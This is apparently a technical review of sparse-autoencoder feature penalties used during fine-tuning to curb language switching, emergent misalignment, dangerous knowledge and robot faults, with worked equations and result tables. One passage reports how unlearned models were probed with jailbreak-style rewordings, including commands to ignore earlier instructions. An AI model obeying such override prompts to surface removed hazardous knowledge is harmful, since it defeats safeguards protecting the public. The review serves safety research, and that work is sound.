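A hinge pushes equally hard on a feature just above its threshold and on one far above it, while the squared penalty pushes harder the further the feature has moved. The difference matters when the task loss pushes the other way. Suppose that each extra unit of activation lowers the task loss by 4. A hinge holds the feature at its threshold if λ is above 4, but doesn't stop it at all if λ is below 4. The squared penalty always lets the feature move a little, to the point where 2λδ = 4, with δ the distance beyond the reference level. So δ is 0.2 when λ is 10 and 0.002 when λ is 1,000. In a real model the benefit to the task varies as the feature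 moves, which makes the difference between the penalties less sharp, but it helps explain why BLOCK-EM's effect grows gradually as λ increases over several orders of magnitude.

Training changes x_t only indirectly, by changing weights. The chain rule carries g_t w back through the trainable layers, starting at the one where the penalty applies. Every token passes through the same weights, so a weight change driven by tokens 1 and 2 will usually move the feature at token 3 as well, even though token 3 contributes nothing to the gradient of BLOCK-EM's penalty.

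The gradient also points along the encoder row w, whereas run-time steering adds or subtracts the decoder direction d. The two were equal in the toy SAE, but they can differ in a real one. This leaves a gap in BLOCK-EM's reasoning, because it selects features by testing what happens when x moves along d, but its loss restrains movement measured along w. Features chosen this way still worked much better than features chosen by activation shift alone, which suggests that the gap is not serious in practice, at least for this SAE.

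### A few encoder rows are enough

The pre-activation w · x + b is a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. Researchers often use linear probes to detect whether a model's activations carry some piece of information. With a ReLU encoder, the SASFT and BLOCK-EM losses are penalties on a handful of these probes and do not use the rest of the SAE. BLOCK-EM's 20 features need about 82,000 of the encoder's roughly 537 million numbers. CRISP's c_t, however, needs the whole encoder because it averages over all features.

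The SAE is therefore used to supply good directions before training begins, and a developer could use a probe from another source in the same formula. A different SAE changes the result only if it supplies different rows for the target features. Deng and colleagues compared the top Chinese and Korean features from six SAEs of different sizes and sparsities, across seven layers. Within a layer, the cosine similarity between the features was typically above 0.85. This suggests that the choice of SAE may matter little for language features, but they define a feature by its decoder direction, so the comparison doesn't directly cover the encoder rows that the loss uses.

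In a top-k encoder, by contrast, whether a feature is on depends on the other features' scores. Suppose k is 2 and three features have scores of 3.0, 2.0 and 1.9. The second feature is on, with an activation of 2.0. If the third score rises to 2.1, the second feature's activation drops to zero, although its score has not changed. A penalty on that activation would then also drop to zero, even though the feature's direction is as strong in x as before. Computing even one activation requires every feature's score, since the encoder has to find the k largest.

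The gradient does not reflect this competition. It is g_t w for a feature among the top k, as with ReLU, and zero for any other feature, however high its score. A penalty on pre-activations avoids the problem because the score is the same linear function of x whichever activation function the encoder applies to it. Computing a JumpReLU activation requires only the feature's own encoder row and threshold, but the activation jumps from zero to the threshold value when the feature turns on.

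Top-k encoders are common enough for this to matter. Ashuach and colleagues define CRISP for either kind of encoder. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated their experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B with an SAE trained by BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of tokens.

### Features that are off, and how to promote one

When a feature is off, a very small change in x leaves its activation at zero, so a loss computed from the activation has zero gradient at that token.

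When the goal is suppression, the lack of gradient on an inactive feature does little harm, since there is nothing to suppress. But the loss also won't push a feature with a pre-activation of −0.01 further below zero, even though a slight change in the text might turn it on.

A zero gradient is a serious problem when the loss is meant to promote a feature. Suppose a developer wants a feature's activation a to reach 0.5 and uses the loss ReLU(0.5 − a)². If the pre-activation f is −0.2, the loss is 0.25 but its gradient is zero, so the loss does nothing to turn the feature on. Promotion is most needed on the tokens where the feature is off. The hinge loss ReLU(0.5 − f), which uses the pre-activation instead, has a value of 0.7 and a slope of −1 at the same point, so training raises f until it reaches 0.5.

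BLOCK-EM has a mild form of the same problem. Its K⁻ terms are meant to keep features from falling below their reference level, but once a feature has turned off at a token, the gradient there is zero even though the loss is not. This may be rare in practice, because the penalty starts to push back as soon as the feature begins to fall, and gradients from tokens where the feature is still on update the same weights. Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that the blocking loss stayed near zero throughout training, which would be unlikely if many K⁻ features had become stuck at zero.

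They suggest that future work could flip the sign of the loss to encourage desired behaviour. Changing only the sign would be risky, because the reward for exceeding the reference level would grow with the square of the distance, without limit. A loss term that encourages a behaviour therefore needs a target level as well as a usable gradient.

Deng and colleagues tested a term that has both. Their reasoning was that a model with strong Thai features on Thai text should be less likely to drift out of Thai. For a language M, the loss is

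L_enhance = mean over tokens in M of Σ_s ReLU(β_s − f_s(x))

where the features s are now those of M itself, and β_s is the feature's average pre-activation on text in M. The test covered Arabic and Thai as source languages, Chinese, Russian and Korean as the languages a model might switch into, and two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. Compared with ordinary SFT, promotion lowered the switching rate in 7 of the 12 cases, left it unchanged in 3 and raised it in 2. The largest absolute drop was from 1.04 to 0.26 per cent, for Arabic into Chinese in Qwen. In the same comparison, suppressing the features of the unwanted language did at least as well in every case, and usually better.

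Most of these rates are close to multiples of 0.087 per cent, or one answer in 1,150, so some of the differences are probably only one or two answers. The consistent advantage of suppression is more convincing than any single figure. It also makes sense, because raising the Thai features does not directly change the Chinese ones, and both can be high at the same token.

### Where to put the threshold

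Deng and colleagues set SASFT's threshold at a language feature's average pre-activation on text in other languages because that average is often negative. If the Chinese feature averages −2 on Thai text, a threshold of zero would not penalize it until it had risen by two units and was about to activate.

They compared the two thresholds on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B, with three languages and two sizes of training set. The average gave less switching in 11 of the 12 settings and tied in the other. These are the results for the larger training set, as the percentage of answers that contained the unwanted language:

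| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary SFT | Threshold at zero | Threshold at the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Chinese | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Russian | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Korean | 3.45 | 1.99 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

For Gemma in Russian, the zero threshold increased switching by 58 per cent compared with ordinary SFT. With the smaller training set, it reduced switching slightly, so the increase may be partly due to chance.

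This comparison also tests whether a loss should use activations or pre-activations, because a pre-activation hinge with its threshold at zero is ReLU(f), which for a ReLU encoder is the activation itself. The result favours pre-activations. CRISP's activation term has the weaker threshold, at zero, but its purpose is unlearning, and nobody has run the same comparison for that.

Because SASFT uses a feature's average value as the threshold, it penalises a large share of tokens in ordinary text, perhaps half, even where the model was never going to switch language. Deng and colleagues suggest that a separate threshold for each token might work better. BLOCK-EM uses its reference model's activations as such a threshold, but a reference model that already switches languages would be a poor standard for SASFT.

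### Which layers to penalise, and which to freeze

A penalty at one layer sends gradients only to that layer and the ones before it. Later layers learn from the task loss alone.

Deng and colleagues tried SASFT on single layers and on blocks of consecutive layers counted back from the last. Blocks reduced switching more, and more reliably, and the main experiments use the last two layers. Among single layers, earlier ones were generally less effective. This may be because the choice of language takes shape mainly in the last layers, or because later layers restore the Chinese signal that an early penalty removed. Freezing the later layers during training would help distinguish these explanations.

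BLOCK-EM's penalty applies at layer 20, so in the standard set-up layers 21 to 32 can adapt to bypass it. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze those layers, misalignment fell from 38 per cent without the penalty to 3 per cent at the high end of the range of λ. The rate of incoherent answers stayed close to its original level even at a λ of 50,000, and the model learned the narrow task as well as it did with all layers trainable.

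When every layer was trainable, misalignment fell about as far, from 40 to 2.8 per cent, but this required a λ of 100,000, at which 12 per cent of the answers were incoherent. Freezing therefore mainly improves the quality of the answers. It does almost nothing to reduce misalignment by itself, since without the loss term the rate was 38 per cent with frozen layers and 40 per cent with every layer trainable. The answers may be better because frozen layers keep processing activations as they did before, while trainable ones adjust to activations that a strong penalty has distorted. The frozen runs used two random seeds and the others three, so small differences between them mean little.

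BLOCK-EM was much weaker when its penalty was applied at the last layer, even though the gradient from there reaches every layer and no layer comes after it. If that result holds with a better-matched SAE, the penalty has to apply where a few features can capture the model's representation of the behaviour, and this matters more than how many layers the gradient reaches. The right place seems to be near the output for language and somewhat earlier for harmful intent. CRISP averages its loss over a chosen set of layers, including layer 24 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 14 in Gemma-2-2B, so it does not depend on a single layer.

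### How many features, and in which direction

In SASFT, penalising several features was clearly better than penalising one for Chinese, but less clearly so for Russian. Deng and colleagues think this may be because the models are stronger in Chinese.

The number of features also changes the strength of the penalty. SASFT and BLOCK-EM sum the terms for all target features, so going from 20 features to 100 can make the feature loss several times larger at the same λ. CRISP averages over features, so adding more does not increase the total in the same way, but it gives each feature less weight. The growth of the summed loss may partly explain why Ustaomeroglu and Qu got the best results from large sets at lower λ.

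The formula also shows why shuffling the signs in BLOCK-EM weakened it so much. Suppose the bad fine-tuning raises a feature from 0.2 to 0.9. If the feature is in K⁺, this adds 0.49 to the loss. If it is wrongly placed in K⁻, the rise adds nothing, and the loss instead penalizes a fall, which would have been harmless. The shuffling result also rules out the idea that BLOCK-EM works just by holding features still or making them smaller.

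### Why λ has no common scale

The best values of λ for SASFT were between 0.0005 and 0.001. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used values up to 100,000 for BLOCK-EM, including 13,000 for their headline result. This difference in λ does not mean that BLOCK-EM restrains the model millions of times more strongly.

Much of the difference comes from how far the feature activations move. When choosing features, Ustaomeroglu and Qu gave extra attention to those whose mean activation had shifted by at least 0.042, which is about 0.0018 when squared. With a λ of 13,000, a shift of that size at every token adds about 23 to the loss for each feature, compared with a cross-entropy of 0.69 for a token with a probability of one half. With a λ of 0.0005, the same shift would add less than a millionth.

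Differences in units also make loss weights hard to compare. The typical length of an activation vector varies between models and layers, and SAEs scale their features differently. If all of a feature's values were ten times larger, a hinge loss would grow tenfold and a squared loss a hundredfold, although the model would behave as before. The scale also depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over features and layers. CRISP's weights are even harder to compare because there are three instead of one, and its loss has no cross-entropy term to measure them against. In the CRISP paper, λ is the multiplier on c_t, written κ above.

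A developer therefore has to search for a suitable λ in each new set-up. Deng and colleagues searched values between 0.00005 and 0.01 while also tuning the learning rate, and Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 combinations of settings. To compare methods fairly, one would measure how much unwanted behaviour remains at a given level of task performance, rather than compare values of λ.

### What the reference model costs

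SASFT needs no reference model during training because its thresholds are fixed in advance. Each target feature adds one multiplication of two vectors per token, a negligible amount of computation.

BLOCK-EM runs the reference model on every batch, without storing the values needed to compute gradients. Ustaomeroglu and Qu give no timings, so the figures here are rough estimates. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so a second forward pass adds about a third. With LoRA, the backward pass takes less computation because it computes no gradients for the weights in the large frozen matrices, so the second forward pass may add close to half. The reference values come from layer 20 of 32, so stopping the reference model there would save three-eighths of the added computation.

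With LoRA, training doesn't need a second copy of the model's eight billion weights in memory, because switching off the adapter restores the reference model. A developer could also compute the reference activations once and store them, since the training text doesn't change. This would save computation only if training made more than one pass over the data, and BLOCK-EM's standard set-up makes just one. Storage would be modest, at 20 numbers per answer token. CRISP's retention term would need far more, because it compares whole activation vectors, which have 4,096 numbers per token at each chosen layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

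## Does a feature penalty work in supervised fine-tuning?

SASFT and CRISP both work on the measures their developers chose. SASFT makes models switch language by mistake less often, and CRISP lowers their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge while mostly preserving performance on related subjects. The value of these results depends on how common the fault was to begin with and, for CRISP, on whether a low test score means that the model has lost the knowledge.

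### Fewer unwanted switches of language

Deng and colleagues had already reduced switches into Chinese by subtracting the Chinese feature at run time. To test the reverse, they took 100 answers that contained no Chinese, picked a random token in each, and added the Chinese feature's direction to the activation vector at the final layer. All five models began to switch into Chinese, and did so more often as the added amount grew. Adding an English feature had little effect. The Chinese feature can therefore cause the switching as well as accompany it. The result is slightly less surprising because the model turns the final layer's vector almost directly into token probabilities, so a Chinese direction there should favour Chinese tokens.

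The main experiment trained Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, and aimed to prevent switches into Chinese, Russian or Korean. Each unwanted language had two training sets, of about 210,000 and 110,000 examples. The larger Chinese set has 100,000 examples in Chinese, 100,000 in English and about 13,000 in other languages. SASFT penalised the two top-ranked features of the unwanted language in each of the last two layers.

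The test prompts came from languages that had little training text. To test for switches into Chinese, the prompts were in Arabic, Thai and Vietnamese, each with only 1,000 training examples. Every model answered each prompt eight times, for a total of 27,568 answers per setting. An answer counted as a switch if it contained at least one Chinese character. Deng and colleagues chose Chinese, Russian and Korean because each has a distinctive script. The same check could not detect a French answer that drifts into English, because both languages use the Latin alphabet.

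They compared SASFT with plain SFT and two other remedies. One adds a penalty on the probability of tokens in the unwanted language (the token penalty). The other follows SFT with reinforcement learning that rewards answers for staying in the right language. These are the average switching rates over the five models, in per cent of answers:

| Unwanted language | Training examples | Plain SFT | Language reward | Token penalty | SASFT |
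|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 210,000 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Chinese | 110,000 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Russian | 210,000 | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Russian | 110,000 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Korean | 210,000 | 1.12 | 1.01 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Korean | 110,000 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

SASFT had a lower rate than plain SFT in all 30 combinations of model, language and training set, and the rate fell by more than half in 23 of them.

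The fault was rare after plain SFT, with 27 of the 30 rates below 1 per cent and a median of 0.57 per cent. The one large rate, 3.45 per cent for Gemma-2-2B and Korean, accounts for most of the high Korean average. Some large percentage drops therefore reflect changes in very few answers. For Gemma-2-9B and Russian with the smaller training set, an 80 per cent drop was from about 14 answers in 27,568 to about 3. Rates in ordinary use may well be lower still, since Deng and colleagues replaced some languages from their first trial with others in which the models switched more often. For a service that answers millions of prompts, though, a fall from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent (the result for Qwen3-8B and Chinese) would prevent about 3,000 faulty answers per million.

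That result is also one of the weak ones, a reduction of only 31 per cent, or 25 per cent with the smaller training set. In seven cases, switching fell by less than half. Five of these involve Chinese, and the other two are Llama with Korean, at 19 and 46 per cent. Russian switching fell by more than half in every case. Penalising more than two features per layer might help with Chinese, since Deng and colleagues found that several Chinese features worked better than one.

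Deng and colleagues report one figure per setting, with no spread over repeated training runs, and they describe no separate set of prompts for choosing λ and the learning rate. Their figures may therefore slightly overstate the method's effect. But chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the results are consistent across 30 settings.

### Why the two rival remedies did less

The token penalty left more switching than SASFT in all 30 settings, although it seems more direct. It adds up the probabilities of all tokens in the unwanted script at every position in an answer, and the loss includes β times the average of these sums.

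A likely reason is that its gradient is small when the unwanted tokens are already improbable. Let P be the summed probability of those tokens. If training lowers all their scores together, P changes at the rate P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when P is 0.001. On nearly all training text the model is very unlikely to switch languages, so the penalty's gradient there is tiny. The gradient of SASFT's hinge stays at full strength whenever the Chinese feature is above its average for that language, even if every Chinese token is improbable. This explanation fits the results but is untested. Tuning may also contribute, because Deng and colleagues report a search for the best λ but none for β.

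The reward baseline uses GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to a prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score is the share of its words in the right language. DeepSeek had used such a reward to reduce language mixing in its R1 model. Deng and colleagues trained the baseline on 10,000 prompts, 1,000 in each of ten languages, with eight answers per prompt.

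This method is poorly suited to rare faults. If 0.8 per cent of answers contain a switch, the chance that a group of eight includes at least one is 1 − 0.992⁸, or about 6 per cent. In the other 94 per cent of groups, the reward provides no information about switching. A longer run, or one on prompts chosen because they provoke the fault, might do much better.

The comparison is also closer than the paper suggests. The reward beat SASFT in two settings, Llama with Korean on the larger training set (0.37 against 0.46 per cent) and Qwen3-8B with Russian on the smaller one (0.06 against 0.07). Several of the percentages printed for the reward on Qwen3-8B do not match the rates beside them. For instance, a fall from 0.96 to 0.70 is printed as 14 per cent but is 27 per cent. The reward's worst result, a rise from 0.37 to 0.95 per cent for Llama with Korean, comes from a run that seems to have damaged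 the model in general, since its score on the HumanEval programming test also fell, from 90 to 77.

In the smaller trial, promoting the original language's features helped less than suppressing the unwanted ones. Promotion did about as well as the reward, with less switching in six of the twelve cases, more in four and the same amount in two.

### What happened to the models' other abilities

Deng and colleagues also tested each model on seven benchmarks of knowledge, programming, translation, reasoning, instruction-following and mathematics, and on average the penalty did no visible harm. Five models and six training sets gave 210 comparisons between SASFT and plain SFT. SASFT scored higher in 115 of them, lower in 92 and the same in 3. It gained more than two points in 31 comparisons and lost more than two in 22.

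Average scores can hide a drop in a specific ability, and translation is the most likely one to be affected. The translation score fell in 19 of 30 comparisons and rose in 10. The largest drop on any benchmark was also in translation, where Gemma-2-9B, trained on the larger set to avoid Russian, fell from 30.5 to 22.9. Qwen3-8B lost 3.9 and 4.6 points in the two Korean settings. The token penalty caused no comparable drop in these three cases, so the feature loss itself may be responsible. Translation requires a model to handle two languages at once, and penalizing one language's features in text of another could plausibly disrupt that.

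Some of the benchmarks could not have shown much damage. After plain SFT, Gemma-2-2B scored between 25 and 30 per cent on MMLU, where guessing among the four options gives 25 per cent. Scores also changed a lot for unrelated reasons. In one setting, Qwen3-8B lost 12 points under the language reward on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations.

### A fault that shares its features with normal behaviour

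*Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team's report, repeats the SASFT results for the two Qwen3 models. It has no new results on language switching, but it adds a case where the team decided against a feature penalty.

The fault is endless repetition, in which a model keeps writing the same text. To find the features behind it, the team compared each repeated token's feature activations at its first and last occurrence in the same answer, so that the token's own meaning would cancel out. Steering the features in both directions confirmed their link to repetition. But the features were also strongly active when the model repeated a question at the user's request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. A loss that suppressed them might have taught the model not to repeat anything. SASFT avoids this problem because the developer can tell from the training text where Chinese belongs, but wanted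 and unwanted repetition can't be separated by anything as simple as the language of a passage.

The team instead used the features to produce examples of the fault. For each prompt, the model wrote all but one of its answers normally and the last one with the repetition feature turned up. Reinforcement learning then scored the whole group. This addresses the weakness that hampered the language reward, because every group now contains an answer likely to show the fault. In Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, repetition on about 10,000 held-out prompts dropped to a very low level early in training, while ordinary reinforcement learning reduced it only modestly. Scores on mathematics problems in several languages rose by 5.6, 2.3 and 5.8 points, but scores for following instructions fell by 1.9, 2.1 and 0.7.

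An earlier attempt to steer the model towards good answers failed. Steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning, and it made the text less fluent, which training would have reinforced. The loss of fluency does no harm when the steered text is used as a bad example.

The team also used features to choose training data. They listed features related to safety, had GPT-4 write prompts from the features' descriptions, and kept only prompts that activated the intended feature in Qwen3-8B. They then fine-tuned the model on general instructions plus 8,000 safety examples:

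| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without feature guidance | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic chosen by feature | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

Training on 4,000 examples chosen by feature raised overall accuracy almost as much as a fifteenfold increase in safety data. The whole gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests, and the model failed to refuse slightly more harmful requests than with either of the other small sets. This method uses no feature loss, so the developer does not have to set a penalty strength but also cannot directly control what happens to the feature during training.

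### Removing dangerous knowledge

Ashuach and colleagues tested CRISP on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computer systems. To check what the model kept, they used school and college questions on general biology or computer science, and the whole of MMLU. They compared CRISP with the two earlier unlearning methods, RMU and ELM. Each method got 200 trial configurations, and the best on a validation set went forward. The results for biology were:

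| Model | Method | Dangerous questions right (%) | General biology right (%) | MMLU (%) | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ELM | 41.4 | 62.2 | 55.3 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | ELM | 27.8 | 40.5 | 35.8 | 0.14 |
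| Gemma-2-2B | RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25 per cent accuracy. In Llama, CRISP removed about 86 per cent of the model's margin over guessing. The model's score in general biology fell by less than three points, compared with nine under RMU and almost fifteen under ELM. This is good evidence that a penalty on selected features does less damage to related knowledge than one that moves the whole activation vector.

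Fluency suffered under every method. Claude Sonnet 4 graded continuations of 100 prompts per subject, and Llama's score fell by more than a third even with CRISP. The grades may favour CRISP slightly, because the same Claude model wrote the 20 passages that CRISP's coherence term trains on. But CRISP's advantage is also clear in the sample texts. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", Llama wrote a jumble of small words after RMU, and after ELM it wrote that it would talk about something else. After CRISP, it explained how viruses use the cell to make proteins.

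Rival methods beat CRISP on some measures. On Gemma, both rivals lowered the dangerous biology score about two points further, but they did much worse on other measures. On computer security in Llama, RMU preserved more of the model's general knowledge (61.2 against 58.9 per cent on MMLU) but removed less of the targeted knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues also tried to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books. In Llama, CRISP removed more of it than RMU did (the model answered 29.5 against 34.2 per cent of questions correctly), but the model's text was less fluent and CRISP came second on the combined score.

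The paper bases its claim of the best results on that combined score, which is the harmonic mean of forgetting, related knowledge, MMLU and two grades for the generated text. Forgetting is therefore only one of five components. The unmodified Llama, which has forgotten nothing, scores 56.6 on biology, below CRISP's 60.1 but above RMU's 52.5. On computer security, the unmodified Gemma beats all three methods, but it answered only 34 per cent of those questions correctly, so there was little to remove. The separate scores are more informative than the combined one, and the evidence for CRISP comes mainly from biology.

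### Does a low score mean the knowledge is gone?

A multiple-choice test only measures whether a model answers direct questions correctly, so a model could fail it and still hold knowledge that another prompt would bring out. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that traces of the knowledge may remain elsewhere in the model, and they leave resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

Rewording the questions is one way to look for such traces. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this for its own method, SSPU, on an instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B. SSPU uses features to guide the direction of training and does not penalise their activations. The developer first finds the features that respond most and least to cybersecurity text. The decoder directions of each group span a subspace, the set of all weighted sums of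 those directions. The most responsive group gives the related subspace, and the least responsive gives the unrelated one. Training then pulls the activation vector on cybersecurity text towards a random vector in the unrelated subspace, while keeping vectors on ordinary text near their original values and penalising any part of a weight change that lies outside the related subspace.

On plain questions, SSPU lowered accuracy by 3.22 per cent more than RMU did. On questions disguised with obscured wording, role play, stories or commands to ignore earlier instructions, SSPU's accuracy was 2.83 per cent below RMU's and 13.59 per cent below that of a model with SAE steering at run time. Run-time steering was thus the easiest of the three to get around, which supports changing the weights instead.

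Small Gemma models score only slightly above chance on these questions, so modest differences are hard to interpret. The text that SSPU is meant to preserve comes from Wikipedia in general, so the experiment, unlike CRISP's, does not measure damage to harmless cybersecurity knowledge. The method also builds its two subspaces separately, so they need not be perpendicular, and a vector in the "unrelated" subspace may still contain some information about the topic.

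Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji (2026) argue in *Neuralyzing the Trace* that no behavioural test can settle whether a model has lost knowledge, since knowledge that survives inside it may resurface under a paraphrase or after a little retraining. They want methods to act on an identified internal representation, so that it is at least clear what has changed. Their own method, SCALPEL, subtracts features at run time without changing the weights, and they do not claim that it deletes anything. CRISP does change the weights, but its loss measures only the activity of chosen features on chosen text. If that activity falls, the model may have lost the facts, or it may have stopped retrieving them in that context. The CRISP-trained model's fluent account of how viruses replicate is harmless and intended, but it shows that much of the subject is still there.

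Zehavi and colleagues also give a reason why feature penalties may struggle with narrow targets, such as everything a model knows about one person. An ordinary SAE learns to reduce reconstruction error. In a simplified model where an activation is a sum of unrelated concepts, that error is

L_rec = Σ_j E_j (1 − C_j)

where E_j is the average squared size of concept j's contribution and C_j is the fraction of it that the SAE captures. In one Qwen model, they measured the main background directions as about 329 times larger, in this sense, than what was left of the target after removing them. With E set to 329 for the background and 1 for the target, capturing one more per cent of the background lowers the error by 3.29, while capturing the whole target lowers it by only 1. The SAE has little incentive to give the target a feature of its own.

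SCALPEL therefore trains the SAE differently, with an extra loss that makes its features respond alike to several rewordings of the same facts and differently to other text. Its features were more selective than a standard SAE's on TOFU, a test in which models forget invented authors, and its results were competitive with RMU's. If the argument is right, CRISP's success with virology is weak evidence of how well it would handle a request to forget one individual, because virology is a broad topic with a large vocabulary that a standard SAE is likely to represent.

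### Classifiers and robots

Wu and colleagues (2025) applied the penalty to a classifier that reads a language model's activation vectors, rather than to the language model itself. They were concerned that such a classifier may rely on features it should ignore because they are sensitive or irrelevant to the task. They find these features with an SAE and penalise the similarity between the feature's direction d and the classifier's weight vector w. When w · d = 0, adding any amount of d to the input x does not change the score, since w · (x + αd) = w · x. They report that this helped classifiers generalise in detecting toxic chat, scoring answers and diagnosing disease. The problem is easier than SASFT's or CRISP's because the language model stays fixed, so the feature cannot change its meaning during training, and no later layers can rebuild what the penalty removed. The classifier could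 still pick up the same information from other, correlated features.

*Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to robot models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. These models sometimes close the gripper on empty air, then move to the destination as if carrying the object. The researchers compare feature activations in runs that failed this way, runs that failed for other reasons and runs that succeeded. A feature scores highly for the fault if its average peak activation in runs with the fault exceeds the mean of its averages in the other two groups. Including other failures is sensible, because otherwise the method might select features for failure in general.

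Their loss, called SOUL, has a part for each direction:

L = mean of z² over fault features, on faulty runs − λ_r × mean of z over success features, on successful runs

where z is a feature's activation in a particular region of the image, such as the gripper, and λ_r sets the weight of the reward. With two robot models, in two simulated environments and on a real robot arm, the fault became 21.7 percentage points less common on average and task success rose by 22.1 points. These effects are much larger than SASFT's in absolute terms, partly because the fault was so much more common. Of the behaviours that had succeeded before training, 89 per cent still did, which means that about one in nine was lost.

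The reward for success features has no upper limit, so λ_r and the length of training have to limit how large it grows. The reward is computed from activations, so it has no gradient wherever a success feature is off.

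## How can a feature term be combined with DPO?

Supervised fine-tuning needs good example answers, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Preference optimisation learns from such judgements, and DPO is one of its most popular forms. A developer can add a feature term to DPO as a separate penalty, as SASFT does with cross-entropy, or build it into the comparison between the two answers, as FPO, from Yin and colleagues, does. The two approaches use much the same components, but their gradients behave differently as training goes on.

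### From preference pairs to the DPO loss

A preference pair is a prompt with two answers, a preferred one (y_w, for "win") and a rejected one (y_l, for "lose"). In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer trains a reward model on these pairs and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss can replace both stages. They start from the goal of the older approach, which is to maximise

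average r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

r(y) is the reward of answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model being trained gives to that answer after the prompt, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are equal. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

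The best possible model for this goal has a known form,

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the reference model finds two answers equally likely and one has a reward 0.2 higher. With β = 0.1, the best model favours that answer by e², or 7.4 to 1. With β = 1, it favours it by only 1.2 to 1.

Rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the model:

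r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley-Terry model of human choices, in which the probability that a person prefers y_w is σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). Z depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the subtraction. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of what remains:

L_DPO = −log σ(m)

m = β log(π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)) − β log(π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l))

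At the start of training, the two models are identical, so the margin m is zero and the loss is 0.693. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −50 and the rejected one −48, and training moves these to −49 and −51. The preferred answer has gained 1 and the rejected one has lost 3, so with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.40 and the loss is 0.513.

The margin would also be 0.40 if training had moved the log-probabilities to −53 and −55, making both answers less likely. The DPO loss does not prevent this, and the probability taken from the two answers goes to other text, which may be no better. *Reg-DPO* (2025), a paper on video generation, attributes DPO's instability to this lack of direct supervision on the answers.

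The slope of the loss with respect to the margin m is −σ(−m), so its size is 0.5 at the start of training, when m = 0, and falls to 0.40 at a margin of 0.40 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. DPO therefore gives less weight to pairs that the model already separates well, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

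### Outside the preference loss or inside it

A feature term placed outside the preference loss gives

L = −log σ(m) + λ L_feature

and one placed inside gives

L = −log σ(m − δ)

where δ is a number computed from the features. A positive δ means that the model needs a larger m to reach the same loss.

Researchers had used both placements for other purposes, and *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) lists several examples. CPO adds an outside term that rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. R-DPO puts a multiple of the difference in length between the two answers inside the sigmoid function σ. The lengths are fixed, so this term has no gradient of its own and only changes the weight of each pair. When the preferred answer is longer, the pair counts for less, because people may have preferred that answer for its length.

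*Reg-DPO* adds a constant r to the fading factor in the preferred example's gradient, which is equivalent to adding an SFT-style loss with weight r outside the DPO loss. The preferred example therefore keeps a weight of at least r, however well the model already separates the pair.

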